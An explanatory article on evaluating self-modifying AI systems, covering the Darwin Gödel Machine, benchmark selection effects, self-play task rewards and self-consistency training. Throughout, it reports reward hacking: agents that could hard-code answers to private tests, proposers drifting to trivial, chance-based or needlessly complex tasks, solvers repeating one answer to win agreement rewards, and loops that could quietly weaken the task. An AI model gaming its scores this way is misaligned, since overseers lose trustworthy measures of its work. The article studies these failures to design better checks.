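# Evaluating self-modifying AI systems with fixed external benchmarks

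## What is a self-modifying AI system, and which of its parts can it change?

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, weights, training data or training tasks and then continues from the changed version. A chatbot that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one has not modified itself, because the next user gets the same chatbot. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, where a revision counts as a lasting improvement to an agent only if it changes something reusable, such as the model's parameters or the software around the model.

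In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design better machines. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of code, which it could rewrite and test. EURISKO had some success, but Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, point out that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune rules that had become useless. Modern systems mostly replace the user's judgment with an automatic score, and a system that can rewrite itself may find a way to rewrite that score too, or to raise it by unintended means.

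### The five parts of an improvement process

One example of a self-modifying AI system is a program that fixes software bugs and changes itself to try to get better at it. The program contains a language model, whose weights are the numbers it learned in training. It also has a harness, which is the code that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and a procedure to follow. The improvement process also needs a source of training tasks (here, bugs to practise on), a scoring method that turns each attempted fix into a number, and a rule for choosing which version of the program to keep. The number used by this rule is the selection score.

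Liu and colleagues use a slightly different division, into model, harness, environment, feedback and "improver", but their parts match these fairly easily. Their environment contains the tasks, and their improver includes the keeping rule.

A system can change its weights, its harness or both. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more stable, and harness edits as faster and easier to undo. Trying a harness edit also takes much less computing than retraining a large model, since the harness is a folder of text files. Most of the systems below edit only the harness.

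### Accepting a change because of a proof

The strictest keeping rule anyone has proposed belongs to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine runs two programs. One deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, what the designers know of the environment, the machine's own initial code and a utility function, meaning a formula for success. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now (time t) to the end of its life (time T):

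u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine, each paired with a candidate proof. When it finds a valid proof that running a program now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine runs that program. The program may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The option of leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, which may find a better rewrite later. The machine therefore rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now is better than waiting. This is how Schmidhuber can show that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

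On paper the Gödel machine needs no fence around its scoring. A rewrite that tampered with the utility function would have to be provably good according to the utility function already in force. (Nothing stops the machine from earning its reward in a way its designers would dislike, if the axioms permit it.)

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but the practical obstacle is that a change's value can depend on things nobody knows how to write a proof about. For example, a tool for running tests ought to help a coding agent, but whether it does depends on how the model's developers trained it and on the task.

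### Accepting a change because of a test

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with test results. The system starts with a single coding agent, built from a language model whose weights never change and a small harness that provides a command line and a file editor. It stores this agent and its descendants in an archive.

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scorers that have few offspring. If α is the share of tasks an agent solved and n the number of its working children, the agent's weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets 0.5. With nine children it gets 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves only a fifth.
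2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task on which the parent failed, together with the parent's code. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as if it were a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The system scores the child on a coding benchmark. In the main experiment every child faced 10 tasks, those that could still edit code faced 50 more, and a child that passed 40% and ranked in the archive's top two faced another 140.
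5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. It does not have to beat its parent.

That last step distinguishes the system from simple hill-climbing, which keeps only the current best. In the main experiment, the best agent's lineage included two drops in score, at iterations 4 and 56. Each time, a child scored below its parent, but its descendants later outscored all earlier agents.

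Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from Python projects, which human reviewers filtered to remove unsolvable ones. The system's best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages, and the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. These results are from 2025 and used models that are now well behind the frontier. OpenHands, a hand-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. It was the best open-source agent at the time whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

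Since the weights stayed fixed, the whole gain came from changes to the harness. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, lists some of them: better file viewing and editing, a check that a proposed fix is valid, a ranking step that picks the best of several attempts at each problem, and a record of what earlier attempts tried and why they failed. A competent engineer would think of most of these changes.

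Zhang and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the system was modifying itself, rather than only searching over harnesses, by having the original agent write every modification, however good its descendants became. The best score on SWE-bench was then 39.0%. When they kept the self-modification but dropped the archive, so that each new agent could only build on the latest working one, the best score was 23.0%. Self-modification seems to have helped, and the archive helped more.

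### What stays fixed

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit only their own harness. The step that turns logs into a proposal is fixed code, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an extension, DGM-Hyperagents, that can rewrite that step too. Other systems change different parts. AIDE², built at the company Weco AI and described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the search can replace some of the AI judges that grade its agents. Absolute Zero, one of the systems in Liu and colleagues' survey, uses self-play training, in which a model writes its own practice problems and updates its weights by trying to solve them.

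| System | Weights | Harness | Source of tasks | Scoring | Rule for what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed | Editable, except the step that proposes changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Fixed | Editable, including the step that proposes changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| AIDE² | Fixed | Editable | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Fixed | Editable | Fixed by the researchers, who vary it in one experiment | AI judges replaceable; the human or objective labels that test the judges are fixed | Fixed |
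| Absolute Zero | Change through training | Fixed | The model writes the tasks | Fixed: a program runs the code and checks the answer | Fixed: training continues from the latest weights |

No system in the table can change all of its parts. *Hyperagents* states in an appendix that every implemented system has a fixed boundary somewhere, if only at its hardware. It gives three reasons for keeping the evaluator outside the editable region: safety, preventing the system from gaming its evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. Comparability matters because a higher score for version 40 than for version 10 doesn't show improvement if version 40 took an easier test.

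### What a score stands for

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring attempts at them. A benchmark is external if the system under test cannot change the tasks or the scoring procedure. Scoring usually relies on ground truth, a correct answer or outcome that someone established independently of the system. On SWE-bench, the ground truth is a set of private tests that the repaired software must pass.

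A benchmark score is usually a measurable proxy for what people care about. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is a proxy for both general programming skill and skill at self-modification. The second use relies on the reasoning that editing one's own code is a programming job. That reasoning is fairly good for a coding agent, but it would be poor for an agent whose tasks were in another field. *Hyperagents* observes that getting better at poetry need not make a system better at rewriting its own software.

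Reward hacking, which Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking, means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a bug-fixing agent that learned what the private tests check could get a perfect score by writing code that returns the expected outputs without fixing the bug.

This worry is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Selection is enough to make a measure a target, even if nobody intends to cheat and the agents don't know that a score exists. A process that produces many variants and keeps the high scorers will keep whatever produces high scores, including things other than real skill.

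### Four properties of a benchmark

A benchmark needs four properties for its score to serve as a check on a self-modifying system. The system cannot edit the benchmark or read its answers, nobody used the benchmark to select the system, and the benchmark still measures something worth knowing. It loses this last property when every serious system scores near the top (saturation) or when its tasks no longer resemble anything people need.

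A benchmark can have any of these properties and lack the others, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a useful example. Its agents ran in isolated environments and modified their own code, but they could not change the benchmark's tasks and tests or the archive. The benchmark was also still informative in 2025, since scores between 20% and 50% leave plenty of room to tell systems apart.

It is less clear whether the system could read the answers. The agent never had access to the private tests while working on a task, but o1 was given both the tests and their results when it diagnosed a failure, and the agent was then told to carry out o1's proposal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could allow solutions to be hard-coded. They checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of it. That is reassuring, though a manual check would more easily catch a copied answer than a general-looking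 change that happens to suit these particular tests. Zhang and colleagues also think SWE-bench was probably in the underlying models' training data.

The benchmark lacked the remaining property because it was used to select agents. Its scores influenced which agents became parents, which ones got a longer test, and which one the researchers reported as the best. The 50.0% on SWE-bench is therefore a selection score. The Polyglot results give some idea of how selection can affect a score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 tasks were not especially easy for it. The gain over the starting agent was about a third smaller on the full benchmark. Some of that difference may be chance, since there were only 50 tasks, but selection would be expected to make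 the gain on those tasks look larger.

The property depends on how researchers use a benchmark, so the same set of tasks can have it in one experiment and lack it in the next. Zhang and colleagues took the agent they had evolved on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, which they had not used to select it. It scored 28.9%, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and close to the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. That is much better evidence of general improvement than the headline figures. The gain was smaller in the reverse test, where the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

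Held-out tasks are tasks that a system never sees during improvement, but their results may still be used to decide which versions to keep. AIDE², for instance, chooses between versions by their scores on data that the agents never observe, so Srikanth and colleagues needed four further benchmarks that had no influence on the choice. Researchers can also spoil such a benchmark later by adjusting the system after seeing the results. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) sensibly treats held-out results that guide a later revision as part of the feedback inside the loop, and requires a fresh held-out test for the revised system.

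## How does a system that writes its own tasks end up with useless ones?

Most of the systems described so far practise on tasks that people wrote, whereas Absolute Zero writes its own. That saves the work of collecting problems, but the system can then fill its training with tasks that teach it nothing, while its scores on those tasks still look good.

### The loop between proposer and solver

In self-play training, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. Some papers call the proposer a conjecturer, challenger or questioner. One model can play both roles under different prompts, or each role can have its own weights.

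Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model for both roles and build the tasks from short Python programs. In the simplest type of task, the solver has to predict what a program will output:

1. The proposer reads a few of its own earlier tasks, then writes a new program and an input for it. For example, the program might sort a list and add up the two smallest numbers, and the input might be the list 7, 2, 9, 4.
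2. A Python interpreter runs the program. If there is no error, the output (here 6) becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output several times. The share of correct predictions is its success rate, p.
4. Each correct prediction earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer earns a reward that depends on p.
5. Training changes the weights to make the better-rewarded behaviour in each role more likely, and the loop starts again.

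Trained this way, a coding model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.2 points across coding and mathematics benchmarks without any human-written training problems. The interpreter ensures that the answer is correct but not that the task is worth attempting, which depends mostly on the proposer's reward.

The idea of a system setting its own tasks is older than language models. In 2017 Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed "asymmetric self-play", and in 2021 OpenAI applied it to robotic manipulation. The proposer earned a reward when the solver failed, as Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. Rewarding failure was fairly safe with robots, because the proposer had to reach each goal itself before setting it, so the goal was at least possible. POET, a 2019 system that generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers, threw out courses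 that were too easy or too hard for its current walkers. A language model, however, can write a mathematics problem that it can't solve, and the problem may have no solution at all.

### What different rewards favour

If the proposer's reward is p, the solver's success rate, the highest-reward task is one the solver always gets right, and the proposer will drift towards questions like "What is 1 + 1?". If the reward is 1 − p, the highest-reward task is one the solver never gets right, and the easiest way to write one is to make it impossible.

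Tasks that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong are useless for training. Common training methods compare the reward for each attempt with the average for the same task, and strengthen whatever did better than average. If all 8 of the solver's attempts succeed, or all 8 fail, every attempt is exactly average and the weights don't change. If 4 succeed, each correct attempt is 0.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. For a success rate of p, the mean square of these differences is p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1/2.

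The solver in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) formulates optimisation problems and writes code for them. It can earn partial credit for a good formulation or for code that runs, so eight failed attempts at a task need not all earn the same reward. The system still drops tasks that the solver gets right in none or all of eight attempts. This favours tasks that the solver has yet to master but has solved at least once, so that it has a success to learn from.

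Absolute Zero's reward for a proposed task is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, except that it is zero when p is 0 or 1. This formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty get the most. Other systems use a reward that peaks at p = 1/2, such as 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, which falls linearly from 1 at p = 1/2 to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1.

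The table shows the scores for four tasks under each of these rewards, with eight attempts at each task. The last row adds a fifth task, guessing whether a hidden coin landed heads or tails.

| Task | Reward = p | Reward = 1 − p | Absolute Zero's reward | Reward that peaks at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved 8 times out of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved 4 times out of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Solved 1 time out of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
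| Solved 0 times out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, guessed correctly 4 times out of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Researchers agree that tasks the solver always or never completes are bad, but their rewards rank the four ordinary tasks between those extremes differently. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to plant bugs in real software and then repair them. Their reward is −0.8 at either extreme and 1 − 1.8p in between, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. A bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.775, while one that it fixes half the time earns 0.1. The reward in *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at p = 1/2, and it would give those two tasks about 0.37 and 1. Chen and colleagues give a reward of 1 to every task between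 the extremes.

Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of p. A solver with a true success rate of 1/8 will fail all eight about a third of the time. The proposer in Absolute Zero then gets zero reward for a task that would usually have scored well.

### Why a coin flip scores so well

The coin-flip task has the same scores as an ordinary task that the solver gets right half the time. It therefore earns full marks under the reward that peaks at 1/2, although there is nothing to learn from it. Its average reward is about 0.73 because the solver won't get exactly four right in every set of eight attempts, but no other task can average higher if the attempts are independent.

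Absolute Zero's reward has the same weakness with different odds. Suppose the task is to guess the suit of a hidden playing card, which the solver gets right with probability q = 1/4. With eight attempts, the average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)^8, or about 0.65, which is almost exactly the highest average any task can achieve. In general, if a reward depends only on the solver's success rate p, some game of chance will earn as much as the best real problem.

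In an appendix, Wei and colleagues discuss strategies that could in theory maximise the proposer's reward, such as introducing a bug that makes the software fail at random. A system can catch simple versions of this by running the same program twice. Ambiguous questions are harder to catch. If a question has two defensible answers but the answer key lists only one, a solver that switches between them will succeed about as often as a coin flip.

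Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Skill Self-Play* that training a proposer only on the reward 1 − 2|p − 1/2| frequently leads to ill-posed or unsolvable tasks whose difficulty is artificial. Their system gives the proposer no reward unless the task passes a set of validity checks. One check requires the solver's most common answer to match the proposer's own. That would remove many ambiguous questions, but if the solver chose at random between two answers, a question would still pass about 36% of the time with eight attempts. The check would also reject a good problem that most attempts get wrong in the same way.

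A gate is a fixed filter that controls which self-written tasks may enter training. Experiments in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), discussed in the next section, suggest that the gate matters more for stability than the choice of reward.

### Failures that researchers have observed

In some systems the tasks did become trivial. *SPELL* (2025) describes a model that learns to work with long documents by writing questions about them. Without its automatic curriculum and its memory of earlier questions, the proposer kept asking similar, trivial questions about the same document, which kept the solver's success rate high. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in software when they simply told the proposer to insert a bug. The bugs became superficial one-line changes that provided little to learn from. The penalty for bugs that the solver always fixes was evidently not enough to prevent this.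 They got better bugs by telling the proposer to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo past changes from the project's history.

In other systems the tasks became needlessly complicated. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero, whose reward also peaks at p = 1/2. R-Zero estimates p from its own answers, a problem discussed in the next section. A measure of the variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their length rather than to any need for deeper reasoning.

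To fix this, they showed the proposer up to five human-written examples each time it wrote a question, and included human-written questions in the solver's training. The questions then stayed about the same length. With a pool of roughly 12,000 human examples, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 49.9 before any self-play.

A system can also write invalid tasks. Huang and colleagues had to leave ordinary self-play out of one comparison on logic puzzles because it failed to produce valid puzzles.

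It isn't clear whether these problems will shrink as models improve. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that tasks that passed the automatic checks but made poor training material were rare, and rarer still with stronger base models. This is mildly encouraging, since most of the experiments described here used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. But most of the experiments were also short, and some kinds of collapse appear only after a long run.

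The outlook is worse in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that the proposer then has no reliable measure of difficulty, so its tasks may swing between trivial and far too hard. This is a prediction, not an observed result. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, argue that self-made tasks are useful only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant. The success rate gives some indication of whether tasks are solvable, but very little of whether they are diverse or relevant.

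### A long run on 3,323 theorems

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a proposer going wrong. The researchers ran self-play for much longer than earlier researchers had, on theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They aimed to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, most of them translated from school, competition and undergraduate mathematics.

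Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role to the proposer and solver. This is the Guide, a judge of task quality. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round:

1. For each theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier.
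2. The solver makes eight attempts at every original theorem and every new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the unproved original and for how cleanly it is stated.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
5. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by 1 − p. This is zero if the solver never proved the new theorem, or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch.

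The Guide's weights stay fixed during self-play, but its instructions reflect human judgment. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems, noted their flaws and adjusted the instructions so that the Guide would score such problems lower.

When the proposer was then trained on difficulty alone, without the Guide, more than 80% of its theorems came to have an "or" in their conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of the originals. These theorems were needlessly complex, but they weren't trivial. They weren't impossible either, since the proposer earned nothing for a theorem that the solver never proved. To prove "A or B or C", the solver has to prove only one of the three, so a long string of alternatives may be an easy way to write a messy theorem that the solver fails to prove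 on most attempts but not all.

The version without the Guide proved fewer of the original theorems at every point in training, although it looked better by the usual measures. It produced far more theorems of usable difficulty, which gave the solver more to train on. With the Guide, the conclusions of the generated theorems stayed close to the originals in length and in how often they contained an "or".

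To compare methods over the long run, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems that each method had proved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the number of attempts the model has generated, R₀ is the starting share, M marks the midpoint of the rise, and B sets its steepness. A is the asymptote, the share the method would approach if training went on forever. Self-Guided Self-Play's asymptote was 7% higher than the asymptote of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method tested, which trained only on the original theorems. Self-Guided Self-Play passed the other method's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds.

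The Guide accounts for a modest part of that gain. The asymptote was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the fitted value can move by about 1.1% when the researchers drop half the data points. Showing the proposer the unproved theorems seems to have mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and the unproved theorems, the proposer still wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer's weights prevented its tasks from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it could write. The result fell between those of ordinary reinforcement learning and the version without the Guide.

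The solver can also leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. Under one alternative training method, the solver's attempts became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so adding self-play brought essentially no benefit.

After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four attempts each. But the small model had made roughly 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, which makes the result less impressive. The proofs are real, and proving these theorems was the aim, but the number proved during training is weak evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

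### Steering the proposer with outside problems

The Guide relies on a language model to judge which problems are good. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead uses a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions to steer a proposer that writes coding tasks. The proposer never sees these problems.

The method relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, which describes how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task and its verified solution, and let h be the average gradient for the 32 reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed task reduces the error on the reference problems by approximately η(g · h). The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

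reward = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when learning the new task would also help with the reference problems. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients stops a task from scoring higher just because its gradient is large. The method still excludes tasks that the solver always or never gets right. Guessing a coin flip would pass that filter, but there is no particular reason for its gradient to point the same way as those of 32 mathematics problems.

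The experiment used Absolute Zero's set-up and a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The table gives average accuracy on three coding benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver's reward only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| With Absolute Zero's proposer reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| With CompassPlay's proposer reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

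CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding result is fairly convincing over three runs, but the mathematics scores varied enough between runs that the difference could be partly luck. Calculating the gradients also takes time. With each method given about 69 hours of processor time, CompassPlay led by about one point on coding and less than one on mathematics.

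The table also suggests that Absolute Zero's proposer reward contributed little. Most of the improvement appeared even when only the solver received a reward, although that comparison is based on a single run.

A system called SOAR tests proposed tasks more directly, by training a copy of the solver on a group of them and checking whether the copy improves on the reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took more processor time than 200 steps of CompassPlay and gave worse results.

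The system cannot edit the 32 problems and the proposer cannot read them, which meets two of the previous section's requirements for a benchmark. But because the problems were used to guide training, they can't also be used to measure its success, so the accuracy figures come from other problems.

In a second experiment on the same 3,323 Lean theorems, the proposer could see its reference, a theorem that the solver had already proved, and had to write a new one. Its reward depended on how closely the gradient for the new proof matched the gradient for the old one. The proposer learned to copy the reference, and by the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many of them identical except for the names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original brought near-copies below 0.5%. With one run of each method, the corrected method needed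 40% less processor time than a plain difficulty reward to prove the same number of theorems, but it finished only slightly ahead, with 2,031 theorems proved to 2,010.

### Weakening a task that already exists

Self-Guided Self-Play, by design, writes easier versions of unproved theorems. These don't distort the score, because only proofs of the original 3,323 theorems count. If a system could replace the originals with the easier versions, its score would rise without its ability improving.

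Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) discuss this risk in *Sol-H3*, a paper about a project at the chip company NVIDIA to speed up MiniMax-H3, a model that generates video. The model starts from random noise and removes it over 49 steps. An automated improvement loop that only had to reduce the running time could silently cut the number of steps. The program would then run faster, but it would be doing a different, easier job. Li and colleagues say that an unconstrained system may do this, but they do not report catching their own system doing it.

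Their remedy is to lock the task specification, which they call the generation contract. The loop may change how the computer carries out the calculation, for example by rearranging data in memory, combining operations or using a different number format, but it may not change the contract. Each candidate must pass a check of its numerical results as well as its speed. An accepted change should then be a faster way of doing the same job. Wei and colleagues take a similar precaution with software bugs, restoring the original test files before scoring a repair so a solver gains nothing by editing the tests.

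In the NVIDIA project, people decided to cut the number of steps from 49 to 4. The finished system produced videos 12.7 to 17 times faster than the original. Cutting the steps would alone make it about 12 times faster if they took up nearly all of the running time. Li and colleagues say that reports should distinguish this kind of saving from a faster way of running a fixed procedure.

It can be hard to tell whether two procedures do the same job. The model needs an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to work with so few steps. Merging these into the main weights is mathematically equivalent to keeping them separate, and in one test it reduced the time to generate a video from 26.3 to 24.8 seconds. But rounding errors changed the output. A dinosaur looked different, a girl had a new hairstyle, and a burst of butterflies came at another moment. Another method took 25.6 seconds and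 reproduced the unmerged output byte for byte on the inputs tested. The released software still merges the weights by default.

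## What happens when the system also checks its own answers?

Absolute Zero gets its correct answers from a Python interpreter, and Self-Guided Self-Play uses Lean to check its answers. Most questions have no such checker. A common substitute is to have the solver attempt each question several times and treat agreement among the attempts as a sign of correctness, which means the system both sets the questions and grades its own answers.

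### Rewarding agreement

A self-consistency reward scores each answer by the fraction of the solver's own attempts that agree with it. If k out of n attempts give the same answer, each of those k attempts receives a reward of k/n.

The previous section's example program sorted the list 7, 2, 9, 4 and added the two smallest numbers, giving 6. A solver that overlooks the sorting might add the first two numbers and answer 9. With 16 attempts, the rewards would be:

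| Attempts answering 6 (right) | Attempts answering 9 (wrong) | Reward for 6 | Reward for 9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 16 | – | 1 | 1 |

The average reward stays the same if the right and wrong answers are swapped. In the third row, the wrong answer earns more than the average reward, so training makes it more common. Once all 16 attempts agree, the weights stop changing, so training can't return the solver to 6.

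A simpler version, majority voting, gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Both rewards can work for a while, because a model's most common answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on majority votes over 32 attempts. On two of their three training sets, its scores on unseen problems roughly doubled, about as good a result as training on true answers.

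On the third set, which had 17,398 problems, the scores peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the reward the model gave itself jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal strategy, since a solver that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. To prevent this, they stopped training early, using a small set of problems with true answers to decide when.

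### When wrong votes cancel out

Training on votes works even though the votes are often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes suggested by a batch of tasks and applies the total to one shared set of weights. If wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel in a large batch. Their total grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the total from correct votes, which push in a common direction, grows roughly in proportion to the batch size.

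They tested this by corrupting true labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the update from clean labels, corrected for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means both updates point the same way. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when they flipped a similar share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. When they flipped about 31% this way, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly in the wrong direction. Labels from majority voting gave a cosine of about 1 on all five models they tested, which suggests that the voting errors were mostly unrelated to each other.

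True answers still gave better results over a whole training run. After 20 steps, the share of test problems on which the model's most common answer was right had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, and to 84.5% with true answers. The gap between the vote-based reward and real accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the run trained on votes, and hardly changed in the run trained on true answers. Twenty steps is also a short run compared with the hundreds of steps before the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Giving the same answer to every question is presumably an error with a strong common direction.

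The starting model matters too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models could learn mathematics and science from self-made rewards, while Llama models, which had seen less relevant material in pretraining, did not generalise. Most of the experiments in this section used Qwen models, so their results may be better than self-marking would achieve with other models.

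### Taking away the gate

People supplied the questions in those experiments, but in self-play the proposer writes them, and a gate may or may not screen them. *Survive or Collapse* separates the effect of the gate from the effect of the rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the output of Python programs it had written. They repeated the experiment in a twin language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ADD(x, MUL(x, y)) gives 8 when x is 2 and y is 3.

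The solver's reward came either from the true output or from agreement among 16 attempts. The proposer always earned more for harder tasks, but the system measured difficulty against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. With the gate on, a task entered training only if the program ran and gave the same output twice, while with it off, the system accepted anything it could parse. The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations of these three settings. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the twin language.

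| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python accuracy | Twin-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
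| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, a solver that never learned the true outputs did almost as well on Python as one that did. The system still depended on the interpreter, which the gate used to reject bad programs, so it needed an outside check more for its questions than for its answers.

With the gate off, every Python run ended below 0.01, far worse than the untrained model. The solvers trained on agreement failed much as the table of 16 attempts would suggest. Within about 200 steps, they were giving themselves full marks for answers that were nearly all wrong, and the gap between their self-awarded reward and their true accuracy had reached roughly 1.0, the largest possible value.

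The solvers trained on true outputs failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output can vary from one run to the next. For example, Python may print the members of a set in a different order each time. A solver can follow such a program correctly and still not match the recorded output. The researchers conclude that the reward became uninformative. An uninformative reward would explain why the solver learned nothing, but it explains less clearly why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero.

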